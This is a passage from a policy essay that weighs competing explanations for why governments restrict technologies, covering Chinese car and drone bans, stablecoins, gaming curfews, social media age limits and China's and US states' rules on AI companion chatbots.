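However, the rule bars Chinese-controlled carmakers from selling cars with these systems even if every sensitive part comes from elsewhere. The bureau argues that a manufacturer has access to the whole car before selling it. The ban also protects American carmakers from strong competitors, and their main lobby group supported the rule and worked with the government to shape it, according to The Record.

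Congress is now considering a stricter law, the Connected Vehicle Security Act. On 2 December 2026, three lawmakers from Michigan and one from Ohio, both centres of the car industry, announced a deal on the bill. It would keep Chinese cars out for at least 15 years, and the House of Representatives was due to vote the following week, as Stumpf reported in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, traces the bill to old worries about Chinese competition and about data reaching Beijing. The bill's lead sponsor, Senator Bernie Moreno, said the country would not "commit industrial suicide". Unions representing car workers, steelworkers and machinists support it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026).

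The bill would also ban cars built in America if Chinese investors own more than 15% of the manufacturer. On the production view, officials should welcome a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio because it would add to American output and jobs. Banning its cars makes more sense if they fear Chinese control, but it also makes sense if they want to shield Ford and General Motors, which would face the competition wherever the cars were built. The American case therefore supports the control view only moderately.

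Neither view explains why the Commerce Department treated Volvo and Polestar differently. The Chinese carmaker Geely controls both companies. Their largest electric SUVs come off the same assembly line in South Carolina and, according to Polestar, run the same software. Yet Nedelea reports in *The U.S. Let Volvo Keep Selling Cars. Polestar Got A No* that the department let Volvo keep selling cars and refused Polestar from the 2027 model year. The department has given no public reason. The Swedish government worked closely with Volvo on its case, and Sweden's trade minister said Polestar did not want the same help. If that help made the difference, the institutions view explains the decisions best.

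Chinese officials want cars in China to have the same remote functions. Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that, from January 2027, newly approved models with driver assistance must support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The industry ministry presents this as a safety standard, which fits the harm view. Whatever the standard's purpose, the government did not treat remote access as a danger in itself.

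China's treatment of Tesla separates control from economic value more clearly. In 2021 the Chinese military banned Teslas from its housing compounds because of their cameras, and some government offices kept them out too. Tesla then began storing its Chinese data in Shanghai. In 2024 its locally built cars passed a data-security review, and the company said local authorities had lifted restrictions on them. Officials had more assurance about where the data went, though the cars were no more useful to China's economy than before. This is good evidence for the control view, although Beijing was also courting foreign investors by then.

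### Drones, inverters and robots

The Federal Communications Commission must approve most radio equipment before companies can sell it in the US. It refuses new approvals for anything on its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. The list has included Huawei equipment since 2021. Owners can keep using equipment they already have.

In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) sets out fears that foreign drones could watch sensitive sites, send data abroad or stop working after a hostile software update. The Chinese company DJI made most of the drones that Americans flew, so the listing was costly for farmers, surveyors and police forces.

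So far this resembles the Huawei case, but the FCC listed drones from every foreign country, including allies. The Chinese government is unlikely to control French drones, for example. The security officials behind the decision openly gave a second reason, that drones "must be produced in the United States" so that the country has a reliable industry in wartime.

Routers followed in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July. Baker McKenzie (2026) counts three such expansions in less than eight months. Inverters convert current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid, and officials feared that foreign firms could switch them off remotely. Officials also feared that someone could take over a robot or use it to spy on Americans, according to the FCC (2026).

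The definition of "foreign" fits the production view better than it fits those fears. Conventus Law explains that an inverter or robot counts as foreign if it fails the Buy American test, which depends partly on how much of the cost of its parts comes from the US. Officials can learn little from that share about who can send the device an update. According to the law firm Pillsbury, inverters and robots that already had approval can keep receiving certain software updates until January 2029. Allowing these updates is sensible because blocking them would leave security holes unfixed, but it also keeps open the route that officials said an attacker might use.

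The exemptions fit the control view better. The FCC left out toy drones, and security officials can clear particular models they judge safe. Fear of foreign control explains why Chinese drones attracted attention in the first place, while the production view better explains why the limits were extended to drones from other countries.

### Stablecoins and mixers

Stablecoins and mixing services are both forms of crypto, and neither makes physical goods, but they differ in whether anyone can stop a payment. A stablecoin's issuer writes the program that governs it and can make that program block transfers from a particular address. A mixer pools coins from many users and lets each withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides the link between the old address and the new one.

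The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy their coins on a lawful order. The order must identify the coins or accounts and be open to legal challenge. American exchanges may offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if that company can and will obey such orders.

Tornado Cash had no such company behind it. Its developers launched the mixer on the Ethereum network in 2019 and gave up the power to change its main programs in 2020. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, then froze about $75,000 of its coins at the listed addresses, but nobody could freeze the mixer's holdings of ether, Ethereum's own currency.

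The US government thus licensed the version of crypto it could freeze and punished the version it couldn't, which fits the control view. It also fits the harm view, because the Treasury was responding to very large thefts. The GENIUS Act exempts ledger software and wallets that people run for themselves from its rules for businesses that offer stablecoins, which Congress would be unlikely to do if it were determined to restrict whatever nobody can control.

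In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the program. The court reasoned that nobody can own or control a program that nobody can change, so it was not "property" under the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025, however, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

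Stablecoins may also have won approval because they help the US government borrow. The reserves behind the coins can include government debt that falls due within 93 days. If foreigners bought $100 billion of new stablecoins and issuers put $80 billion of the proceeds into Treasury bills, demand for government debt would rise by $80 billion, provided the buyers hadn't sold Treasury bills to pay for the coins. When President Trump signed the act, the White House listed demand for Treasury debt among its benefits.

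Demand for government debt, together with the crypto industry's lobbying, explains the US decision to promote stablecoins better than the control view does. But demand for debt doesn't explain why the US required issuers to be able to freeze the coins. That requirement makes them less attractive to some foreign buyers, so it works slightly against selling more debt. The control view explains the requirement better.

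China's policy suggests that a government won't necessarily approve a stablecoin just because it can have the coin frozen. Beijing could easily compel a Chinese issuer to freeze tokens, yet it bans stablecoin business on the mainland. Even Hong Kong, which licenses issuers, had approved only two of 36 applicants by April 2026, according to China Policy. The most likely reason is that China, unlike the US, limits how much money its citizens can move abroad. A stablecoin could help people evade those limits before officials noticed, so Beijing may still be worried about control, but of the currency as a whole.

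### Private tutoring

Private tutoring was one of the easiest industries for the Chinese state to control. Its companies had registered owners and classrooms in known locations, and the largest were listed in New York, so they had to publish accounts. The companies mostly taught the state curriculum to prepare children for state exams.

The government suppressed the business anyway. The July 2021 rules banned profits from tutoring in school subjects and barred companies from raising money on stock markets or holding these classes on weekends and school holidays. By early 2022, the education ministry reported that the number of companies offering such classes in person had fallen from 124,000 to fewer than 10,000. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people.

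The control view does not easily explain this ban. The rules also barred foreign investors and foreign curricula, which suggests some concern about who influences children, but a government worried only about influence could have banned the foreign curricula and let the companies keep operating. The ban may even have reduced control, since some parents hired tutors to teach at home, where inspectors rarely saw them.

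The harm view better fits the government's aims, which were to reduce families' stress and costs and to encourage births. Two months earlier, the government had raised the limit on children to three per couple. The production view also has some support, because when every family pays for extra lessons to move its child up the same exam ranking, much of the spending cancels out. But some children do learn more, and abruptly closing an industry that employed many young graduates did not help production. Tutoring is therefore fairly strong evidence against the control view, but weaker evidence for any one alternative.

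### Persuasive products that China promotes

After the government closed its classrooms, New Oriental survived partly by moving into livestream selling. A few months after the closure, in December 2021, it launched a channel on which former teachers sold farm produce. By the following summer one of them, Dong Yuhui, had become a national celebrity for teaching English vocabulary while selling steak and rice.

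Officials had been promoting rural livestream selling for some time. In April 2020 Xi Jinping visited a village in Shaanxi province that sold mushrooms this way and said e-commerce had great potential for selling farm products. That spring, mayors and county leaders went on air to sell local goods that the pandemic had left unsold. In July the labour ministry added livestream selling to its list of recognised occupations.

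A broadcast that sells mushrooms and one that earns virtual gifts can run on the same app with the same identity checks, and the state can stop either just as quickly. Controllability therefore can't explain why officials encouraged the first and limited the second. The two differ in economic value because the mushroom broadcast brings farmers customers, whereas nobody has to produce anything to supply a virtual gift. This favours the production view quite strongly. The main alternative is the harm view, since children were spending their parents' money on gifts and were much less likely to spend it on mushrooms.

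The state also praises some games. *Black Myth: Wukong*, which the Hangzhou studio Game Science released in August 2024, is based on a classic Chinese novel and sold 10 million copies in three days. A foreign ministry spokesperson said it reflected the appeal of Chinese culture, and Shanxi province used it to advertise the temples that appear in it. The control view explains why officials would tolerate an approved game, but not why they would celebrate it. Tourism and exports are a modest economic reason, but national prestige is probably a better explanation, and none of the four views covers it well. The game also has an ending and players pay for it only once, so it raises fewer worries about compulsive play than games that sell extras every day.

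State media apps add almost nothing to production. In January 2019 the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department launched Xuexi Qiangguo, whose name means roughly "study to make the nation strong" and puns on Xi Jinping's surname. Users earn points by logging on, reading articles, watching videos and answering quizzes, and some employers checked their staff's scores. The points for logging on resemble the daily rewards that the press administration tried to ban from games in 2023. Chinese officials evidently don't object to habit-forming design when they choose what people see. This is only moderate evidence for the control view over the production view, because any ruling party has reasons to promote its own message.

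### Chips for a rival

American limits on chip exports don't belong in the table because they concern how a rival uses a technology, not how Americans do. In October 2022, two months after Congress approved billions of dollars for chip plants, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse. The chips used to train a customer-service program can also help design weapons. Once the chips reach a Chinese data centre, American officials can't easily see how they are used or get them back, so export is the last point at which officials have much control.

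The export controls cost American companies a lot. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions for China to comply with the rules, and the U.S. government restricted those as well in 2023. When it restricted another chip made for China, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. A government that simply wanted the largest possible chip industry would not have imposed these controls, but one that wanted to stay ahead of China might have. Because the production view includes national power as well as output, the controls count against a narrow version of that view but give the control view little advantage.

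President Trump's later decisions make security a less complete explanation. In August 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he announced that the company could sell the much more powerful H200 there for a 25% share. These payments do not reduce the security risk of a rival having the chips.

Chinese officials raised the same objection to Nvidia that Western governments had raised to Huawei. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden means of tracking its location or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, although Chinese manufacturers could not yet supply enough good substitutes. The officials may have feared American control or wanted to give Huawei's AI chips a larger market.

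## What governments do when their limits fail

Officials sometimes find that they can't enforce a limit as well as they expected. Teenagers borrow a grandparent's account, Bitcoin miners hide their machines, and foreign companies ignore a deadline. How a government responds is evidence of why it wanted the limit.

An official who wants control can enforce a failed limit more strictly, redesign it or drop it. Dropping it can make sense because a useless limit takes up inspectors' time and people learn to hide what they do. An official who mainly wants parents' approval has less reason to do any of this. The limit already shows parents that the government cares, and admitting that it doesn't work would weaken that impression. This official would probably keep the limit, announce that it was working and avoid checking closely whether it was.

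A government may raise penalties to make its limits work or to gain publicity, so stricter penalties alone don't show which motive it has. Better evidence is whether it measures how far the limits have failed and carries out routine enforcement that few voters notice.

### China's gaming limits

The largest study of China's gaming limits found no sign that the 2019 limit worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used records from Unity, whose software many studios use to build games and track playtime. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion player profiles in mainland China in the 11 weeks before and after the limit began. The researchers counted a profile as a heavy player in any week when it logged more than four hours a day on six days.

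The average share of profiles that played heavily each week was 0.77% before the limit and 0.88% afterwards. The limit probably didn't cause this increase, because heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Russia and Sweden, which had no such rule. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling of the odds of heavy play as unimportant.

But the records don't include players' ages, and the limit applied only to minors. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of Unity's heavy players, and the limit stopped all of them from playing heavily, the share of profiles playing heavily would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. That share often changed by more than this from one week to the next, so even a perfectly effective limit would have been hard to detect in the study.

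The study provides even less evidence about the stricter 2021 rule, because its main analysis ends in January 2020, when minors could still play every day. At reviewers' request, Zendle and colleagues repeated the comparison for the period around September 2021 and again found no fall. However, they still didn't know players' ages, and most of the games came from small companies, whose games teenagers may have turned to when Tencent shut them out.

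Surveys of young people suggest that the 2021 rule reduced gaming. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) compared minors with slightly older teenagers in a national survey before and after the rule, and found "substantial but incomplete compliance". In an earlier version of the paper, Wang estimated that the share of high-school students under 18 who played games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points relative to those over 18, from a starting level of 58%. Their internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day. Wang found no detectable improvement in their grades and no clear increase in study time.

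Younger children reported even better compliance. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of nearly 11. They put compliance at 93.6%, and average play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. But that is still about five hours a week, and the rule normally allows three. Offline games, which the rule doesn't cover, may account for some of the difference.

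Children also found substitutes. *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* (Wang) used estimates of iPhone app downloads and revenue, and found that use of gaming apps fell after the 2021 rule while use of social media and e-books rose. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 459 rural teenagers and found that weekly play fell over the following year, although it had no unrestricted group for comparison. Of the teenagers who showed signs of smartphone addiction, 45% did not own a smartphone and were presumably using someone else's.

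In November 2022 a government-run industry body declared that gaming addiction among minors had been "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). The body said more than 75% of young players now played for less than three hours a week, up from about 68% the year before. That was a smaller improvement than the announcement implied. The same report found that children were watching more short videos, and that studying ranked fifth among the ways they used the time they saved, behind scrolling social media and texting friends.

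On balance, the Chinese response looks more like an attempt to make the limit work than a show. Officials declared victory, as we would expect if they wanted approval, but they also did plenty of work that most parents never saw, such as connecting games to the identity system and checking apps remotely. The inspectors who fined the small company in Xiamen were hardly trying to impress the whole country. The "minor mode" that regulators later proposed would also make it harder for children to escape the limit by switching from games to videos.

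### South Korea's curfew

For ten years, South Korea kept a gaming curfew that did very little. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) analysed national surveys of about 244,000 adolescents from 2011 to 2015. It compared changes among those the curfew covered, who were 15 or under, with changes among older teenagers. In 2012 the curfew reduced internet use by 3.6 minutes a day. By 2014 the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and the study found no change in internet addiction or sleep in any year.

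Surveys can miss changes in how particular people behave. *Protecting consumers from themselves* (2020) used individual players' records instead and found that the curfew did reduce children's playing time on average. It had less effect on heavy players, though, and the heaviest may even have played more.

When South Korea's government announced in August 2021 that it would repeal its game curfew for children, ministries said the law was outdated and had no positive effect, as Bahk reported in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. The Korea Times editorial *Lifting game curfew* (2021) agreed that the curfew had stopped working long before.

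It had been obvious for years that teenagers were moving to phones. Every two years, the ministry in charge reviewed whether to extend the curfew to phone games, and it kept exempting them. An official who wanted to control what children did at midnight would have covered phones or dropped the curfew sooner. Keeping a curfew on computers while teenagers played on phones fits the approval motive better. The repeal is harder to interpret, because game companies had long lobbied for it and the adults-only rule for *Minecraft* had just made the law look ridiculous.

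### Bitcoin mining after the ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining at first looked like a complete success. Local governments began closing mines in the spring and early summer of 2021, before the national notice that September. In October, Mathis (2021) reported in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* that the crackdown had effectively eliminated mining in China. By the end of August, the United States had 35.4% of the world's mining power, and its mining activity had more than doubled since April.

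In May 2022, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* reported that covert mining had made China a major centre again. China had 21.1% of global mining power, in figures running to January 2022, according to Blockworks. The estimate of Chinese mining power had jumped to about 30 exahashes per second in September 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion calculations). Nobody could have bought and installed that many machines in a month, so probably many miners had kept operating and hidden their location.

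The latest estimate, for late 2025, puts China's share of Bitcoin mining at about 14%, behind only the United States and Russia. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the recovery to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in energy-rich provinces. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* says the estimate comes from data on mining groups, machine sales and the software miners install, and can change with the method.

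China's share is therefore smaller than it was in early 2022, but the industry has grown so much that 14% is now about 145 exahashes per second. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, that is nearly five times the computing power of September 2021. Energy use has grown much less, because newer machines do more calculations with the same electricity.

A large mine is difficult to hide because it is a building full of hot, noisy machines, and a grid company can see how much electricity it uses unless its owner generates power on site. Under the control view, it is therefore more like a factory than a chat group. Chinese officials could probably have found most large mines if they had badly wanted to close them all, so the rebound suggests that they lacked determination more than ability.

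The production view explains this best. The planning agency's complaint about wasted energy is weaker where a remote province has more power than it can sell. Local officials may also prefer a paying customer to an idle power station, even if Beijing has ordered otherwise, which fits the institutions view. The approval motive explains little, because few Chinese parents were demanding action against mining.

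### Australia and Malaysia

Australia found within months that its age limit on social media accounts was working poorly. Its online-safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before the limit took effect in December 2025, and about 1,000 of them again in March and April. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The law restricts accounts but not viewing, so some of that use was allowed.

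Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. After three months, more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. To isolate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it and found no clear difference. But they had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

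Most children who kept their accounts did not need to trick the platform. Half of those who still had an account told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. 18% said it had estimated their age incorrectly, and 37% had listed themselves as 16 or older. The eSafety commissioner told senators that one app relied on an outside service that let children retry their age scan 24 times a day, according to The Nightly's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*.

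The limit may also have made it harder for parents to notice their children's social media use. The share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23% to 33%.

In March 2026 the regulator announced that it was moving to "an enforcement stance" against five platforms (eSafety, *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). By late May it had not fined any of them. To win a case, it has to prove that a company did not take reasonable steps, and showing that children still have accounts is not enough.

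On 29 June, the government announced that it would double the maximum fine and proposed letting the regulator demand documents from platforms, app stores and the companies that check ages (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). The government pointed out that platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts, but this figure overstates how many children were affected because one child can have several accounts. A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026).

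The government can easily double a fine that no company has yet had to pay. The power to demand documents is better evidence that it wants the limit to work, because that power addresses the regulator's actual difficulty and few voters will hear of it. The government also did not need to repair the law to keep parents happy, since about 68% of them supported it both before the limit and three months later. Publishing unflattering figures also seems odd if the government wants only approval, although eSafety is independent and the law requires a review.

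Malaysia had less power over the companies. Its ban on accounts for under-16s was due to start on 1 June 2026, with checks on existing users phased in over six months. DW reported that companies faced fines of up to 10 million ringgit ($2.5 million) if they didn't comply. Meta spends about that much on lobbying in the United States each month. By the start date, technology companies had not explained how they would comply, according to Fortune (2026). They declined to carry out the identity checks, and the government postponed the ban until January 2027.

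Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had called the ban necessary and linked social media to the killing of a 16-year-old girl by a schoolmate, so he could not easily abandon the ban. The government could have blocked the platforms, but that would have cut off millions of adults as well. Delay let the government keep its promise of a ban without enforcing it, which fits the approval motive. It also gave officials time to negotiate, as a government that sincerely wanted the checks might do.

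### Nepal

In late August 2025, Nepal's government gave social media companies seven days to register with the communications ministry and name someone in the country who would be accountable for them. TikTok had already registered, but Meta, Google and X did not. On 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp.

Officials said they wanted to stop fraud, hate speech and fake accounts. They also had some reason to think a ban would make the companies comply. Nepal had banned TikTok in November 2023 and restored it in August 2024, after the company agreed to cooperate with the authorities.

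On 8 September thousands of young people marched in Kathmandu, and police opened fire. Nineteen people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests grew. On 9 September crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. In all, more than 70 people died in the unrest.

The ban set off the protests, but Nepalis had larger grievances. For weeks, they had been sharing videos that contrasted the holidays and designer clothes of politicians' children with the lives of ordinary people. About a fifth of young people looking for work could not find it, and hundreds of thousands of Nepalis left each year for jobs abroad. The same few ageing leaders had taken turns as prime minister for years. The government fell after lifting the ban, so by then anger over corruption and the shootings must have mattered more than access to Facebook.

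The demand for registration fits the control view closely, because the government wanted someone it could hold responsible. Oli may instead have wanted to silence the videos about politicians' children, but many of those videos were on TikTok, which stayed online because it had registered. Lifting the ban provides almost no evidence of motive, since nearly any government would have done the same with 19 people dead and crowds in the streets.

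### Serious about what?

A government might repair a failed limit because it wants control or because it wants to prevent harm, so Australia's response shows more clearly that its government is serious about the age limit than why. The harm view still fits better, because the new powers are for keeping children off platforms and don't help officials monitor what adults write there.

The timing of these decisions fits poorly with the control view, since officials anxious about losing control should be eager to find out whether a limit works. South Korea kept its curfew for three years after Choi and colleagues published their results. China tightened its limit in 2021 after parents complained, two years before Zendle and colleagues published theirs. Chinese officials may have known more than independent researchers, who could not see the data that game companies had to collect on how long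 minors played.

Whether China's gaming limit failed also depends on what officials wanted from it. The 2021 rule largely worked if they mainly wanted children to play less, but Wang's results indicate that it failed if they wanted better students, as one version of the production view suggests. Officials have celebrated the fall in gaming hours and have not revised the rule to improve grades, which suggests that they were worried about gaming itself, or were trying to satisfy parents who were.

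## AI that converses and persuades

A company can use one AI model to comfort a lonely widower, write a campaign speech and fix a website. Governments may treat these uses very differently, so predictions based on the four views need to address each capability separately instead of AI as a whole.

The control view predicts that officials will worry less about AI companions than about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A companion usually runs on one company's servers and talks to one person at a time. The harm view predicts the strictest limits on AI that hurts children. The production view predicts support for AI that makes workers more productive and little interest in AI that keeps people company. The institutions view predicts that governments' responses will vary by country.

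| Capability | Control view | Harm view | Production view | Institutions view | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Tolerate | Restrict, above all for children | Neglect | Restrict for children, less where companies lobby well or courts protect speech | **Strong** |
| Political persuasion | Restrict rivals' use, promote the state's own | Restrict deception by anyone | Neglect | Restrict where courts are weak, permit where they protect speech | **Strong** |
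| Synthetic media | Require labels and real names | Ban sexual fakes and fraud | Promote for film and advertising | Ban sexual fakes; American courts protect political ones | Partial |
| Factory automation | Promote | Allow, with safety standards | Promote | Promote, more slowly where unions are strong | Little |
| Surveillance | Promote | Limit where it hurts innocent people | Promote if it raises output or exports | Promote unless courts or voters object | **Strong** |
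| Coding and cyber work | Limit attack tools to vetted users | Limit attack tools, allow ordinary coding | Promote | Promote until an attack causes alarm | Partial |
| Open-weight release | Restrict | Restrict once a model can do serious damage | Promote if it helps domestic companies | Permit until an incident causes alarm | **Strong** |
| Autonomous general agents | Restrict until officials can stop them | Restrict in proportion to the damage they do | Promote | Permit until an incident causes alarm | **Strong** |

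Governments had already acted on several of these capabilities by 2026, and people can easily make a theory fit past events. A correct prediction in the table therefore supports a view less than a wrong one counts against it.

### China's rules on AI companions

Chinese users have built virtual lovers modelled on television characters and recreated dead relatives with customised voices, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies, including the planning agency and the police ministry, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July.

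They forbid companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual relative or romantic partner. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Companies must provide a mode for minors with optional time limits and let parents block particular characters, restrict spending and see how their child uses the service.

Other rules protect adults too. A company must make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and must end the conversation when the user asks instead of trying to prolong it. It may not flatter people so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to watch the time. The text of the rule applies this reminder to everyone, although Sixth Tone and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026),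 describe it as a measure for users who seem dependent.

Companies must also assess a service's safety and send the results to the provincial internet regulator when they launch the service, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to check for the assessment before listing an app. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. These fines are trivial for a large company, but regulators can also shut the service down.

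The scope of the measures shows their motive more clearly than the reminders do. The measures cover only "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. A company therefore has to interrupt a user who spends two hours telling a companion chatbot about a divorce, but doesn't have to remind an employee who drafts reports with a chatbot for eight hours.

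Both conversations may run on the same model and servers, so controllability can't explain why the measures cover only one of them. The measures' ban on content that threatens the state doesn't explain why companions needed separate rules either, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI already impose political limits on ordinary chatbots.

The harm view and the production view can both explain the scope, since a work assistant is less likely to make someone emotionally dependent and more likely to raise output. Officials' attitude to companionship helps to decide between them. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports that the measures encourage companies to expand into childcare, companionship for the elderly and support for people with special needs. Dong and Wang (2026) point out in a Sun Yat-sen University journal that the State Council had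 already called in 2025 for faster development of companion-type applications. A government that thought companionship useless would not have done this. It might still have economic reasons, because China has 323 million people aged 60 or over and a machine that talks to them could save some labour. But encouraging companions for the old while banning virtual partners for the young fits the harm view better.

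### From the draft to the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025 was much broader. Comparing it with the final text shows which rules officials would relax.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a humanlike AI | Sustained emotional interaction, with work, education and other tasks excluded |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners, even with consent |
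| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Imitation allowed, with guidance and risk warnings |
| User threatens suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training AI on users' chats | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
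| Penalties | Warnings and suspension | Fines added |

Regulators mostly relaxed the rules that would have burdened companies the most, and tightened the main rule on children. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, had expected the relaxation. They thought the draft's definition could cover nearly every chatbot, and that requiring consent to train on conversations would make Chinese AI companies much less competitive. They also cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly appearing in a private conversation might make a suicidal person feel worse.

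So the production view, or lobbying, helps explain why the rules became narrower, while the harm view explains what was left. Officials also removed the draft's stated aim of preventing "misuse and loss of control". This is slight evidence against the control view, since Chinese documents routinely use such phrases.

A People's Daily commentary defended the ban on virtual partners for minors, saying that virtual partners waste children's study time, weaken their social skills and sometimes expose them to pornography. It added that many apps' minor modes were a formality because the apps didn't check users' identities. The production view would lead us to expect only the argument about study time.

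### Doubao and Qwen withdraw their agents

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are China's two largest consumer AI apps, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both let people build "agents", characters with a fixed personality and way of speaking. On 3 July Doubao announced that it would remove the feature on 15 July, and the next day Qwen said it would start disabling its agents on 10 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app in June.

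The measures did not require these withdrawals. Adults may still have virtual partners, and many of the agents that disappeared were tutors or assistants. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that the rules leave companies to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and the three companies responded similarly, removing custom characters and keeping the general assistant. This was an easy way to avoid a dispute with regulators. Because the withdrawals went further than officials had asked, they are poor evidence of what officials wanted.

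ABC News carried an Associated Press report about Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and lost him without getting to say goodbye. The companions had not helped users organise, but losing them led others to delete the apps in protest or urge people to telephone the authorities.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters. According to Just Security, Beijing Daily tested Maoxiang's mode for minors and found only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese. But the app's privacy policy still said only that it "may" check ages, and a child could register with an adult's details, as children do to play games.

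Smaller apps kept running after 15 July, and several began asking for identity documents as users arrived from Doubao and Qwen. Reports from July and August describe companies changing their products but mention no punishment by officials. Officials had acted against companion apps earlier, mostly over sexual content. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao over suggestive content that harmed minors.

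China's leaders want more births, and some Chinese people suspect that the rules are meant to push lonely adults to find real partners and have children. One woman told the Associated Press that the authorities ban any app that keeps women too engaged to give birth. The rule against dependence does apply to adults, but the outright ban on virtual partners covers only people under 18, whom the government isn't encouraging to start families.

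### American and European rules

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if they might otherwise think it is a person. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, keep sexually explicit material from known minors, and remind those minors every three hours to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services, and remind all users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

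Both laws exempt bots used only for customer service and make exceptions for some work and research tools, much as China's measures do. Lobbying may explain some such exceptions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were helping draft state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

Oregon and Washington have passed chatbot laws that take effect in January 2027. Their provisions for minors target particular tricks, such as a companion chatbot pretending to feel abandoned when the user tries to leave. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that many of these bills copy age checks and bans from social media laws that didn't work, and prefers parental controls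 and safeguards against documented harms.

The House and Senate disagree on children's online safety legislation. The House passed a package on 29 June 2026, in a vote that PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described as overwhelming. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

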